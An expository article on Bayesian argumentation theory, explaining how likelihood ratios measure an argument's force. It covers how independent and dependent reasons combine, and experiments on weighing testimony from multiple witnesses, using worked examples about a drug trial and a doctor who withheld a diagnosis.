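# When a more elaborated argument deserves more credence

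## How Bayesian theory measures the force of an argument

Bayesian argumentation theory, an approach in psychology and philosophy, uses probability to judge how good an argument is. It treats a reason as evidence, so an argument's quality depends on how much hearing it should change a rational listener's confidence in the conclusion. The approach took shape in the early 2000s, largely to try to explain why some everyday arguments deserve to convince people while others of the same form do not.

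Bayesian theory can help determine when a fuller argument deserves more belief than a shorter one. After giving one reason, a speaker can elaborate by giving a second, describing the first at greater length, defending a premise, replying to an objection or just continuing to talk. Any of these may persuade a listener, but judging whether they should requires some measure of how strong the argument was before the speaker added to it.

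People's reactions alone cannot measure an argument's force. Psychologists who study persuasion often establish "argument quality" by asking a test group which arguments seem strong. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, objects that such ratings show only what one group found strong, not whether the group was right. Inferring that an argument ought to convince people because it does convince them derives an "ought" from an "is", so a standard of quality needs its own justification.

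### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Odds express the same information in a form that makes the arithmetic easier. The odds of a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so a credence of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the credence again.

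Bayes' rule fixes how a new piece of information should change a credence. For a conclusion C and a reason R, its odds form is:

P(C|R) / P(not-C|R) = P(R|C) / P(R|not-C) × P(C) / P(not-C)

Here P(C|R) means the probability of C given R. The left-hand side is the odds on the conclusion after the listener has learned the reason, and the last term is the odds before. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reason if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. So the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

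Suppose a pharmacist gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a new drug is safe, and then learns that a trial found no side effects. A safe drug would pass such a trial 90 per cent of the time, and a harmful drug 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. The odds that the drug is safe therefore rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, point out that the force of evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true relative to how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true has the same force whatever the two probabilities are. They add that people may find such comparisons easier than estimating absolute probabilities. In their example, crowds of people with cameras support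 the claim that London is a tourist destination, because one would expect fewer of them in a city without tourists. Cars with four wheels do not support it, because one would see them either way. The cars have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reason with that ratio should leave credence unchanged.

A high likelihood ratio does not require a causal link between reason and conclusion. Hahn notes that shoe size is evidence of reading ability because both increase with age, although no law connects the two.

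### Hearing an argument as learning something

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, the psychologists who did most of the early work on this approach, apply Bayes' rule to arguments by treating hearing an argument as a form of learning. The listener learns the reason, then revises their credence in the conclusion as a scientist would after a measurement. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, summarize this as "argumentation is learning" and extend the idea to premises from a source the listener only partly trusts.

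On this approach, the listener asks how the reason would have come about if the conclusion were true, and how it would have come about if the conclusion were false. The second question is easy to skip. Hahn's main example, the argument that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects, shows why it matters. If nobody has run any trials, it is true that no trial has found side effects, but this would be just as true of a poison, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the argument is worthless. Once trials exist, they could reveal a harmful drug's side effects, so finding none is some evidence that the drug is safe. If the pharmacist's trial were so thorough that a harmful drug would pass only one time in twenty, the ratio would be 18 and the credence would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95.

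An argument's wording and form can stay the same whether the researchers ran one trial or fifty, and whether they were careful or sloppy. Hahn concludes that the force of an ordinary argument must come from its content.

That conclusion conflicts with a long tradition of teaching people to recognize bad arguments by their form. Critical thinking textbooks list "fallacies", forms of argument that seem convincing but aren't. One is the argument from ignorance, such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." The drug argument also relies on an absence of evidence, yet people reasonably take medicines because of it. Hahn and Oaksford's explanation is that good tests exist for side effects, but nobody has a test likely to detect ghosts (and most people already doubt that ghosts exist).

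An argument from a missing disproof can be weak or strong, depending on the circumstances. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) illustrates this with a staff picnic. Someone asks the organiser whether Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this is hardly a reason to expect Smith. If everybody has answered, it shows that he is coming. In between, its force depends on how many people have replied. The example answers the objection that the two arguments may differ in form, and that the ghost argument's step from a missing disproof to the existence of something is perhaps the real fallacy. The paper also reports an experiment in which 72 students rated arguments about four topics. Arguments of the ghost form got 3.4 out of 10 on average, but 6.2 when the question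 was whether a book was on the library shelf and the evidence came from the library's catalogue. These ratings don't prove that the students judged correctly, but they suggest that people attend to content when they judge arguments of this kind.

Bayesian theory treats other fallacies similarly. An appeal to authority is poor when the authority would have made the same claim whether or not it was true, and good when the authority is an expert whose opinions track the facts. Slippery-slope arguments are about what to do, so their strength also depends on how much the feared outcome matters. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the warning that a ban on automatic weapons is the first step to a communist state is weak because the slide is improbable. If legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and reggae listening, only the increase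 in heroin use would be much of an argument against legalising it.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) tested whether people's judgments of arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes follow Bayesian theory. Korb, working independently, analysed a range of traditional fallacies in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* and also found more merit in them than textbooks usually do. Hahn says that the Bayesian approach extends to most of the traditional fallacies, but that only a handful have had a detailed probabilistic analysis.

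### Force and resulting credence

The pharmacist moved from 0.5 to 0.75. A more sceptical colleague, who starts at 0.2 and hears of the same trial, should end at about 0.43. The argument is equally good in both cases, and the two still disagree about the drug because they started from different probabilities.

The force of an argument is how far it should shift a listener's credence, and the likelihood ratio measures it. The resulting credence also depends on the listener's starting credence. Hahn and Oaksford draw this distinction in their 2006 article, and it matters most when the starting credence is very low or very high. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 100 is very forceful, but it raises a credence of 0.001 only to about 0.09. A listener who starts with a credence of 0.99 still has that credence after hearing a useless argument.

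The literature uses "strength" for both the credence that results from an argument and the change in credence it brings about. Hahn and colleagues, in the picnic paper, define the strength of an argument as the probability of the conclusion once the listener has the evidence. In their other experiment, they asked 73 people how convinced a character in a dialogue should now be, which is also a question about resulting credence. Hahn's 2020 article instead ranks arguments by the change in belief they bring about. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, keep "strength" for the resulting credence and use "force" for the change.

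Godden and Zenker measure an argument's force as the new credence minus the old one. This is a legitimate measure, but it varies with the starting credence even when the argument stays the same. The trial adds 0.25 to the pharmacist's credence but would add only about 0.03 to the credence of someone who began at 0.95. The likelihood ratio is more convenient for comparing a short argument with a longer version of it, because it separates what the argument contributes from what the listener already thought.

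*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses the same device to simulate persuasion. Its simulator scores each piece of an argument for its force, its relevance to a belief and its direction, then converts these scores into a likelihood ratio. A fully supportive piece with a scaled force of 1 doubles the odds on the belief. Because the force score includes a weighting for rhetoric, it may help predict how much people will change their minds, but it does not measure how much they should.

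### What other standards leave unmeasured

The oldest standard for arguments is logical validity. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Most everyday arguments fail this test, including every version of the drug argument, so validity cannot rank one version above another. A valid argument can also be useless. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but *Rational argument, rational inference* explains why it is as poor as an argument can be. Its premise is the same as its conclusion, so the premise can never raise anyone's credence in the conclusion.

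Validity still has value. Eva and Hartmann argue that a general preference for valid forms follows from Bayesian principles, even when the listener is unsure of the premises. But when premises are uncertain, valid and invalid arguments both support their conclusions only to some degree, and validity does not measure that degree.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a different analysis in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He divided an argument into a claim, the data behind it, a "warrant" that justifies the step from data to claim, "backing" for the warrant, possible rebuttals, and qualifiers such as "probably". Hahn grants that this helps people see what an argument consists of, but she objects that it gives almost no guidance on how good the parts are. She constructs a nonsense argument that fills the slots without supporting its claim. Grading arguments by counting Toulmin's components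 would reward a speaker for adding a warrant or backing even if the addition were worthless.

Informal logicians, who study argument in ordinary language, ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. This comes closer to the Bayesian view. Godden and Zenker translate "relevant" as raising the probability of the conclusion, and "sufficient" as raising it past some threshold, such as one half. Problems arise when people ignore any reason that fails to reach the threshold on its own. Godden and Zenker imagine a claim with a credence of 0.17 and four reasons for it. Each reason has a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false. The first reason raises the credence only to about 0.25, so a listener who judged each reason separately by a threshold of one half would discard all four. Yet together they raise the credence to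 about 0.61, provided that they are independent of one another.

An informal logician can answer that the test was always meant for the whole set of reasons. Godden and Zenker find this reply unsatisfactory because it requires the listener to store up weak reasons until together they are sufficient. In the meantime, the listener's other beliefs, some of which may depend on the claim, stay out of date. Their case against using a threshold to measure a reason is convincing, but a threshold is still useful for deciding when to accept or act on a claim.

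### The objection that the numbers are subjective

The probabilities in Bayes' rule are degrees of belief, which differ from person to person. Critics object that the theory therefore provides no objective measure of an argument's force, because the starting credence and likelihoods a person chooses determine the result. Some argumentation theorists, including Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis, have also complained that exact numbers are usually unavailable.

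The second complaint is easier to answer. Hahn and Oaksford compare credences to measurements of length, where the number of decimal places that matter depends on the purpose. People can use a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", or ranges, and then check whether the conclusion would change if the numbers were somewhat different.

The main reply to the charge of subjectivity is that probability theory restricts which credences can go together. Hahn compares it with logic, which can also show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent but can't establish that someone's premises are true. For example, a person who gives a claim a credence of 0.7 must give its denial 0.3. Even specialists violate less obvious constraints. In another of their examples, Godden and Zenker give a claim a credence of 0.3 and a reason a credence of 0.2, and assume that the reason has a probability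 of 0.8 if the claim is true. The probability that the claim and the reason are both true would then be 0.24, which is higher than the probability of the reason alone, so nobody can coherently hold all three numbers.

Hahn argues that coherence matters partly because someone who bets in line with incoherent credences can face a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. She also cites formal results that tie coherence and Bayesian updating to accuracy, when error is measured as the squared gap between a credence and the truth.

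The reply works well for starting credences. Two people who begin far apart can still agree on which of two arguments has more force if they agree about the likelihoods. With enough good evidence, their credences will also converge, unless one of them began at exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change. Hahn and Oaksford regard the remaining disagreement as a virtue of the theory, because people who share little evidence often do disagree reasonably.

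It works less well for the likelihoods themselves. If one pharmacist thinks that harmful drugs pass such trials 30 per cent of the time and another thinks 80 per cent, they disagree about the force of the argument, though both may be coherent. They can use the theory to locate their dispute, then look up how often trials of this design have missed known harms. Ethics has no such record, so a moral example needs more caution.

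### A doctor's silence, and six ways to say more

A doctor finds that a patient has a terminal illness and withholds the diagnosis from her. Suppose a listener who knows nothing else about the case starts with a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that the doctor acted wrongly.

A speaker now argues that withholding the diagnosis was wrong because the patient had asked to know the truth, however bad it was. Suppose the listener considers such a request four times as probable in a case where withholding the diagnosis was wrong as in a case where it was not. Then the odds become 4 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.8. The figure of four is only an illustration, and someone who thinks that doctors may often override such requests would choose a lower one. The calculation also assumes that a moral reason can be treated as evidence, which Bayes' rule cannot establish.

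The speaker may stop there or elaborate. Six kinds of elaboration are worth distinguishing:

| Kind of elaboration | What the speaker might add |
|---|---|
| A new reason | "Because she didn't know, she lost the chance to put her affairs in order." |
| A repeated reason | "She had made it clear that she wanted to hear the facts." |
| Added detail or steps | "She asked on the evening before the scan, while her sister was in the room." |
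| Backing | "A nurse wrote the request down in the patient's notes." |
| An answer to an objection | "The doctor was afraid that she would despair, but a psychiatrist had found her calm and well able to cope." |
| Padding | "This is a very serious matter, and one that calls for the most careful thought." |

"Backing" is slightly broader here than in Toulmin's scheme, because it covers support for a premise as well as support for the step from premise to conclusion. The nurse's note is backing because it makes the premise that the patient asked more credible, but would give no separate reason to blame the doctor if the patient had not asked. Padding is text that adds no reason, backing or answer to an objection.

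The same sentence can matter more to some listeners than to others, depending on what they doubt. The nurse's note matters to someone who doubts that the patient made the request, but hardly at all to someone who was already sure of it. The psychiatrist's opinion addresses a worry that some listeners never had. The sister's presence seems incidental until someone asks who else could confirm the story.

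## Why independent reasons add up

A speaker can give several reasons to think that the doctor acted wrongly. If the reasons are independent in a particular sense, the listener can calculate how strongly they together support that conclusion by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

### From one reason to several

Suppose a listener learns two reasons, R1 and R2, for a conclusion C. The listener can treat the pair as a single piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio:

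P(R1 and R2|C) / P(R1 and R2|not-C)

Knowing the ratio for each reason separately is not usually enough to work this out, because the reasons may be connected. The exception is when they are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether the conclusion was true, learning one reason would not change the probability of the other. The probability of both reasons if C is true is then P(R1|C) × P(R2|C), just as the probability of two heads is the probability of one head times the probability of another. The same goes for the case in which C is false, so the ratio for the pair becomes:

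P(R1|C) / P(R1|not-C) × P(R2|C) / P(R2|not-C)

The combined likelihood ratio of two independent reasons, R1 and R2, is the product of their individual likelihood ratios. Each further independent reason multiplies the result by its own likelihood ratio, and the order in which the listener hears the reasons makes no difference.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(ratio for R1) + log(ratio for R2) + …

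Independent reasons add up in log-odds, not in credences. If each of two reasons would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.8 on its own, each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they bring the odds to 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94. Adding the two gains of 0.3 would instead give an impossible credence of 1.1.

### Four reasons to blame the doctor

Suppose that, instead of the patient's request to know the truth, the speaker has four weaker reasons. The patient lost the chance to put her affairs in order. The doctor told her brother the diagnosis without her permission. She went through a painful treatment believing it might cure her. The doctor later admitted dreading the conversation. Suppose also that the listener considers each of these twice as likely if the doctor acted wrongly as if the doctor did not, and that the four are conditionally independent.

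| Reasons heard | Odds that the doctor acted wrongly | Log-odds (base 2) | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One | 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Two | 4 to 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Three | 8 to 1 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Four | 16 to 1 | 4 | 0.94 |

Every reason doubles the odds, and so adds 1 to the log-odds, but the first raises the credence by 0.17 and the fourth by only 0.05. The gains in credence shrink because the listener is approaching certainty, not because the later reasons are weaker. For a listener who began at 0.05, the gains would grow, from about 0.045 for the first reason to 0.16 for the fourth.

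Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, plot the same process for a listener who starts with a credence of 0.4 and receives units of evidence one at a time. The credence rises faster when each unit has a higher likelihood ratio.

Enough weak reasons can outweigh a strong one. A single reason with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.91, less than the four weak reasons do together. Three of the weak reasons, with a combined ratio of 8, would fall just short of the strong one. If each weak reason had a ratio of only 1.1, it would take 25 of them to outweigh the strong one.

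Reasons against the conclusion go into the same sum. Suppose the listener learns that the patient had attempted suicide after an earlier diagnosis, and considers this four times as probable if the doctor did not act wrongly as if the doctor did. Its likelihood ratio is 1/4, so it subtracts 2 from the log-odds. The odds fall from 16:1 to 4:1, and the credence from 0.94 to 0.8. A second, equally strong reason against the conclusion would return the credence to 0.5, even though the listener still accepts all four of the speaker's reasons.

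### The strongest reason, or the average

People who have no time for this arithmetic need some shortcut. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a post on an internet forum, raises the question of whether to judge a group of arguments by the sum, the maximum, the minimum or the mean of their quality, while granting that the ideal is closer to Bayesian updating. Two of these shortcuts are easy to compare with multiplication, starting each time from a credence of 0.5:

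| Rule | Four reasons with a ratio of 2 | One reason with a ratio of 10 and one with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihood ratios | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Take the strongest reason only | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Average the credences that each reason would produce alone | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For the four equal reasons, both shortcuts give 0.67, the same confidence the listener had after hearing one. Averaging does worse when the reasons differ in strength, because a listener who has heard the strong reason becomes less confident after hearing a weaker one, even though both favour the conclusion.

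The forum poster had earlier concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones. This is false as a general rule, but it has some merit when the individual ratios are hard to estimate. A listener who thinks that each of 25 reasons has a ratio of 1.1 will arrive at odds of about 11 to 1. If the true ratio is 1.05, the odds should be only about 3.4 to 1, and if it is 1, the reasons are worthless. A small error in each ratio becomes a large error in the odds when all 25 errors are in the same direction. However, a listener who relies on one strong reason has no support left if it turns out to be false, whereas if one of the four reasons against the doctor is false, the other three still give odds of 8 to 1.

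### Convergent and linked arguments

Argumentation theorists have also proposed counting only the strongest reason in some arguments. They call an argument convergent if each reason supports the conclusion separately, and linked if the premises support it together. Stephen Thomas introduced the distinction in 1977, according to *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014).

Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, illustrates convergent and linked arguments with a fire at a university. If Virgil and Vanessa each say that there is a fire, the argument is convergent, because either report alone would be some reason to believe it. The argument is linked if its premises are that smoke is coming from the university and that if there is smoke there, there is a fire, because the conclusion doesn't follow without both premises.

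Walton gives each kind its own rule. In a convergent argument, the conclusion gets the plausibility of the most plausible premise (MAX). In a linked argument, it gets the plausibility of the least plausible premise (MIN), a principle Walton adapts from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. The MAX-MIN rule combines the two. In one of Walton's examples, a passerby reports smoke and the fire chief reports a fire. The premise about the passerby has a plausibility of 0.9, but the step from that report to a fire has only 0.2. The figures for the fire chief are 0.6 and 0.8. MIN gives 0.2 for the passerby and 0.6 for the fire chief, and MAX gives the conclusion the higher value, 0.6.

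Walton justifies the rule by considering how a critic would attack each argument. To defeat a linked argument, the critic needs to refute only one premise, and will choose the weakest. If the argument is convergent, refuting one premise leaves the other in place, so the critic may as well start with the strongest. This is good advice about which premise to attack first, but it doesn't show that two unrefuted reasons give no more support than one.

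Suppose Virgil's report has a likelihood ratio of 9 and Vanessa's has a ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, Virgil's report raises the credence to 0.9, and Vanessa's then raises it to 0.96. Under MAX, it would stay at 0.9. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that someone following MAX would treat a single witness as equivalent to that witness plus thousands of only slightly less reliable independent witnesses.

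Walton sometimes words the rule more cautiously, saying that the conclusion is "at least as plausible" as the best premise. This is true of independent reasons that all support the same conclusion, but it leaves open how much the other reasons add. Windes and Hastings, two writers on debate whom Walton discusses, held that both the number of arguments and their plausibility can matter, and advised speakers to use as many lines of argument as possible. In their example, three arguments support the claim that the corn crop of an imaginary country, Dullnia, is failing: the country is buying corn abroad, an agricultural expert who went there says that the crop is failing, and there has been a drought.

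Walton also considers a rule from a 1980s artificial intelligence program that does let separate arguments accumulate. If two arguments give a conclusion "confidence factors" of A and B, the combined factor is A + B − A × B, so 0.36 and 0.56 combine to about 0.72. He objects that the two arguments might share a premise. If they do, the premise should not be counted twice, but Vanessa's report should still count if she saw the fire for herself.

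MIN also fails, and Walton himself supplies a counterexample. The premises are that a coin's first flip will be heads and that its second will be heads, and the conclusion is that both will be. Each premise has a probability of 0.5, but the conclusion has a probability of only 0.25.

A conclusion can also be more probable than its weakest premise. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.8 that the patient asked for the truth and 0.7 that doctors must tell patients who ask, and the two premises are independent. The probability that both are true is 0.56. If the doctor could have acted wrongly only in that case, the conclusion that the doctor acted wrongly also has a probability of 0.56. But if the listener thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the doctor acted wrongly for some other reason when at least one premise is false, the probability of the conclusion rises to 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5, or 0.78.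 MIN gives 0.7 in both cases.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also give the wrong result when premises are linked. Suppose the speaker says that the patient ticked box B on her admission form, and that ticking box B is a request to hear any diagnosis in full. Either fact alone would give a listener no reason to change their mind, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Together they show that the patient asked to know, which had a ratio of 4 in the original example. The two facts are not conditionally independent, so the listener has to assess them as a pair.

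A Bayesian listener can assess the premises of any argument jointly, and so does not have to decide whether the argument is linked or convergent. This helps because the decision can be difficult. Yu and Zenker (2022) call it "a problem unsolved" in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* allows that there may be no fact of the matter for some arguments.

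### Experiments on the amount of evidence

People find arguments more convincing when there is more evidence, at least when the difference is large and easy to see. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) tested this in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* with short dialogues, including one about the safety of a drug. The speaker relied on one study or test in some versions and on fifty in others. This difference affected participants' judgments, as did how strongly the other character already believed the conclusion. But the experiment covered only two topics, and Hahn and colleagues acknowledged in the picnic paper that a change from one to fifty seems impossible to ignore.

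In their 2009 article, Hahn and colleagues varied both the amount of evidence and its source. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales arguments on four topics, such as whether a drug was safe and whether a shop had a certain dress. In the drug dialogue, one character says the drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He has read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other character should be.

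Ratings were higher for the stronger evidence and for the more reliable source, and the source had the larger effect. Ratings were particularly high when strong evidence came from a reliable source, as Bayesian theory predicts. If the email reporting fifty experiments is unreliable, the experiments may never have happened, so a listener can't simply multiply fifty likelihood ratios.

These experiments show that people respond to quantity in the right direction, but a scale from 0 to 10 is too coarse to show whether they respond by the right amount, which would mean multiplying the ratios. Fifty independent trials with a ratio of only 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of about 117. With the pharmacist's ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be about 7 × 10²³, which no real set of trials could justify, since trials tend to share methods and blind spots.

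### Corroboration from weaker witnesses

People do much worse when they have to combine reasons of unequal strength. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 people in the United States to imagine a business in which petty cash has gone missing. Five employees say that someone stole it. One of them, Chris, reports 95 per cent of thefts, and the other four each report 15 per cent. Each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a theft when there hasn't been one.

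A report from Chris therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and one from any of the others has a ratio of 1.5. The participants ranked five combinations of independent reports from most to least convincing:

| Who reports a theft | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.5 | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris and Alan | 14.25 | 0.93 | 8 |
| Chris | 9.5 | 0.90 | 22 |
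| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 5.06 | 0.84 | 29 |
| Brad and David | 2.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Edward | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0 |

Only five people got the whole order right, though the average confidence was 82 per cent. Nearly half put the four weak witnesses first. Having more witnesses can make up for low reliability, but here it would have taken six weak ones to outweigh Chris.

The 22 people who put Chris first made a stranger mistake. They considered him more convincing alone than with Alan's support, yet 18 of them correctly ranked Brad and David above Edward. So most of them seem to have understood that a weak witness can strengthen a case, but not that he can strengthen one that is already strong. Phillips and colleagues suggest that they may have been averaging, since Alan lowers the average quality of the evidence. Simple averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it would make Brad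 and David as convincing as Edward. The low hit rate may also have misled people. A report from a witness who misses 85 per cent of thefts is still evidence, because he is even less likely to report a theft when there hasn't been one.

In a second study, the researchers asked participants for probabilities instead of rankings. When one or two weaker witnesses supported Chris, only about 42 or 43 per cent raised their estimates, while between 32 and 42 per cent lowered them.

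Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch then tried to make the task easier. In a 2025 paper, also called *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, they describe giving 60 people the reports one at a time and asking after each whether a theft was now more likely, less likely or just as likely as before. When Alan backed up Chris, 28 people correctly answered "more likely", 27 said that nothing had changed and 5 said "less likely". Even when David backed up the equally unreliable Edward, 24 people saw no change. Only 19 of the 60 answered correctly at all four stages.

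People's median estimates fell further below the correct values with each report. After Chris's report the median was 89.5 per cent, close to the correct 90.5. It rose to 90 after Alan's report and stayed there after Brad's, when it should have risen to 93.4 and then 95.5. When the reports came from Edward, David and Brad, the medians were 55, 62 and 67.5 per cent, but should have been 60, 69 and 77.

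Far fewer people lowered their estimates in this version than in the previous study, so that error seems to depend partly on how researchers present the evidence. The belief that another witness changes nothing was more persistent. Phillips and colleagues note that it matches the MAX-MIN rule, in which only the strongest of several separate reasons counts. All three studies used the same story and error rates, so they don't establish how common the mistake is with ordinary arguments, which seldom include percentages.

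### What the addition requires

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reasons are conditionally independent, but such reasons can still be related. If theft and no theft are equally likely, the probability that Chris will report a theft is 52.5 per cent before anyone speaks. Once Alan has reported one, a theft is more probable, so the probability that Chris will report it rises to 61 per cent. The two reports are connected only because both depend on whether there was a theft. For someone who already knew whether the cash had been stolen, Alan's report would not change the probability that Chris would report a theft.

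The four reasons to blame the doctor probably do not meet this condition exactly. A doctor who dreads telling a patient the truth is more likely to tell the patient's brother instead, whether or not it was wrong to withhold the diagnosis. The combined ratio should therefore be somewhat less than 16. If one of the reasons guaranteed the other three, the ratio would be only 2.

The listener also needs a fair sample of the reasons that exist. The speaker may have known of eight equally strong reasons, four on each side, and mentioned only the four against the doctor. Even if those four are true and independent of each other, the listener would end up at 0.94 when all eight together support only 0.5. A listener who suspects this should move less than the multiplication suggests, and should find out the doctor's side.

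## Reasons that share a source

The four reasons to blame the doctor would multiply the odds by 16 only if they were conditionally independent. Most real sets of reasons are not, because they rest partly on the same facts or come from people who have spoken to each other. Any such link that breaks conditional independence is called a dependence.

### What a repetition adds

When two reasons may be dependent, the likelihood ratio for the pair is:

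P(R1 and R2|C) / P(R1 and R2|not-C) = P(R1|C) / P(R1|not-C) × P(R2|R1 and C) / P(R2|R1 and not-C)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of R2 for a listener who already knows R1. If the reasons are conditionally independent, knowing R1 does not change this ratio, and the listener can multiply the separate ratios as before.

Suppose the speaker says that the patient had asked to know the truth, and then adds that she had made clear she wanted to hear the facts. If both sentences describe the same request, a listener who accepts the first already knows that the second is true, whether or not the doctor acted wrongly. The last factor is therefore 1 divided by 1, and the credence stays at 0.8. The first sentence screens off the second, meaning that once the listener knows the first, the second no longer bears on the conclusion.

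Reasons that overlap only in part are worth more than this. In their 2025 article, Pilditch and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that a thunderstorm tomorrow is as likely as not, and then hears from two friends, Alex and Jessie, that there will be one. Weather forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. The article's results imply that each friend also passes on a forecast correctly 80 per cent of the time. Alex's report raises the credence to 0.68, and the value of Jessie's depends on where she got it:

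| Where Jessie's report comes from | Likelihood ratio of her report, given Alex's | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats whatever Alex says | 1 | 0.68 |
| She heard the same forecast as Alex | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| She heard a separate forecast | 2.13 | 0.82 |

Jessie's report adds some support even when she heard the same forecast as Alex, because Alex might have misheard it. Her report makes it more probable that the forecast was for a storm. If Alex never made mistakes, his report alone would raise the credence to 0.8 and hers would add nothing.

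A hundred more friends who had heard that same forecast could remove every doubt about what the forecaster said. But the forecaster would still be wrong one time in five, so these friends could never raise the credence above 0.8. Two friends who heard separate forecasts are enough to raise it to 0.82.

### The effective number of reasons

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The value of such a group often has an upper limit, and they describe these limits as "remarkably low".

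The calculation is easiest to follow with measurements. Suppose k instruments measure the same quantity. Their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ², and the errors of any two instruments have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives the variance of the average reading as:

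(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent readings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal shows how many independent instruments the k dependent ones are worth:

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between instruments but not the error they share. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, credit Clemen and Winkler with the formula for how much one more correlated expert adds, and summarize the surprising result as "usually very little".

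The same formula can apply to credences. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) considers experts who each state a probability. He assumes that their log-odds follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether the claim is true or false. If the experts are equally good and none is over- or underconfident, the listener should add up the shifts in log-odds that each expert alone would justify, then divide by 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

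Suppose the four reasons to blame the doctor behave like four such experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and that ρ is 0.5. They are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6 independent reasons. The odds become 2 to the power of 1.6, which is about 3 to 1, so the credence is 0.75 rather than 0.94. The table shows the credence for other numbers of reasons and other correlations, always starting from 0.5:

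| Number of reasons | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the fourth reason adds only a tenth of an independent reason, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. However many more reasons the speaker finds, the credence will never exceed 0.8, the level that the patient's request to know the truth would produce alone. These reasons are redundant, meaning that each adds little once the listener knows the others.

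The relevant correlation is the one that would remain if we already knew whether the doctor had acted wrongly. Nobody has measured it for reasons to blame a doctor, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The table shows how much the answer depends on this value.

Averaging is a poor way to combine independent reasons, but it works better when the reasons are dependent. Suppose a listener thinks an event is as likely as not, then hears one expert give it a probability of 0.7 and another give it 0.8. If the experts are independent, the listener should end at 0.90. If their correlation is 0.95, Kahn's model gives 0.76, close to the average. Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as any method when they were, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Averaging was worse at low correlations but matched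 the best methods once the correlation reached 0.5.

### Jurors who have the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which agreement can make up for weak evidence. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors are conditionally independent, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries don't meet the second condition. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer will suspect that the evidence is misleading and so expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. In Condorcet's model, however, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

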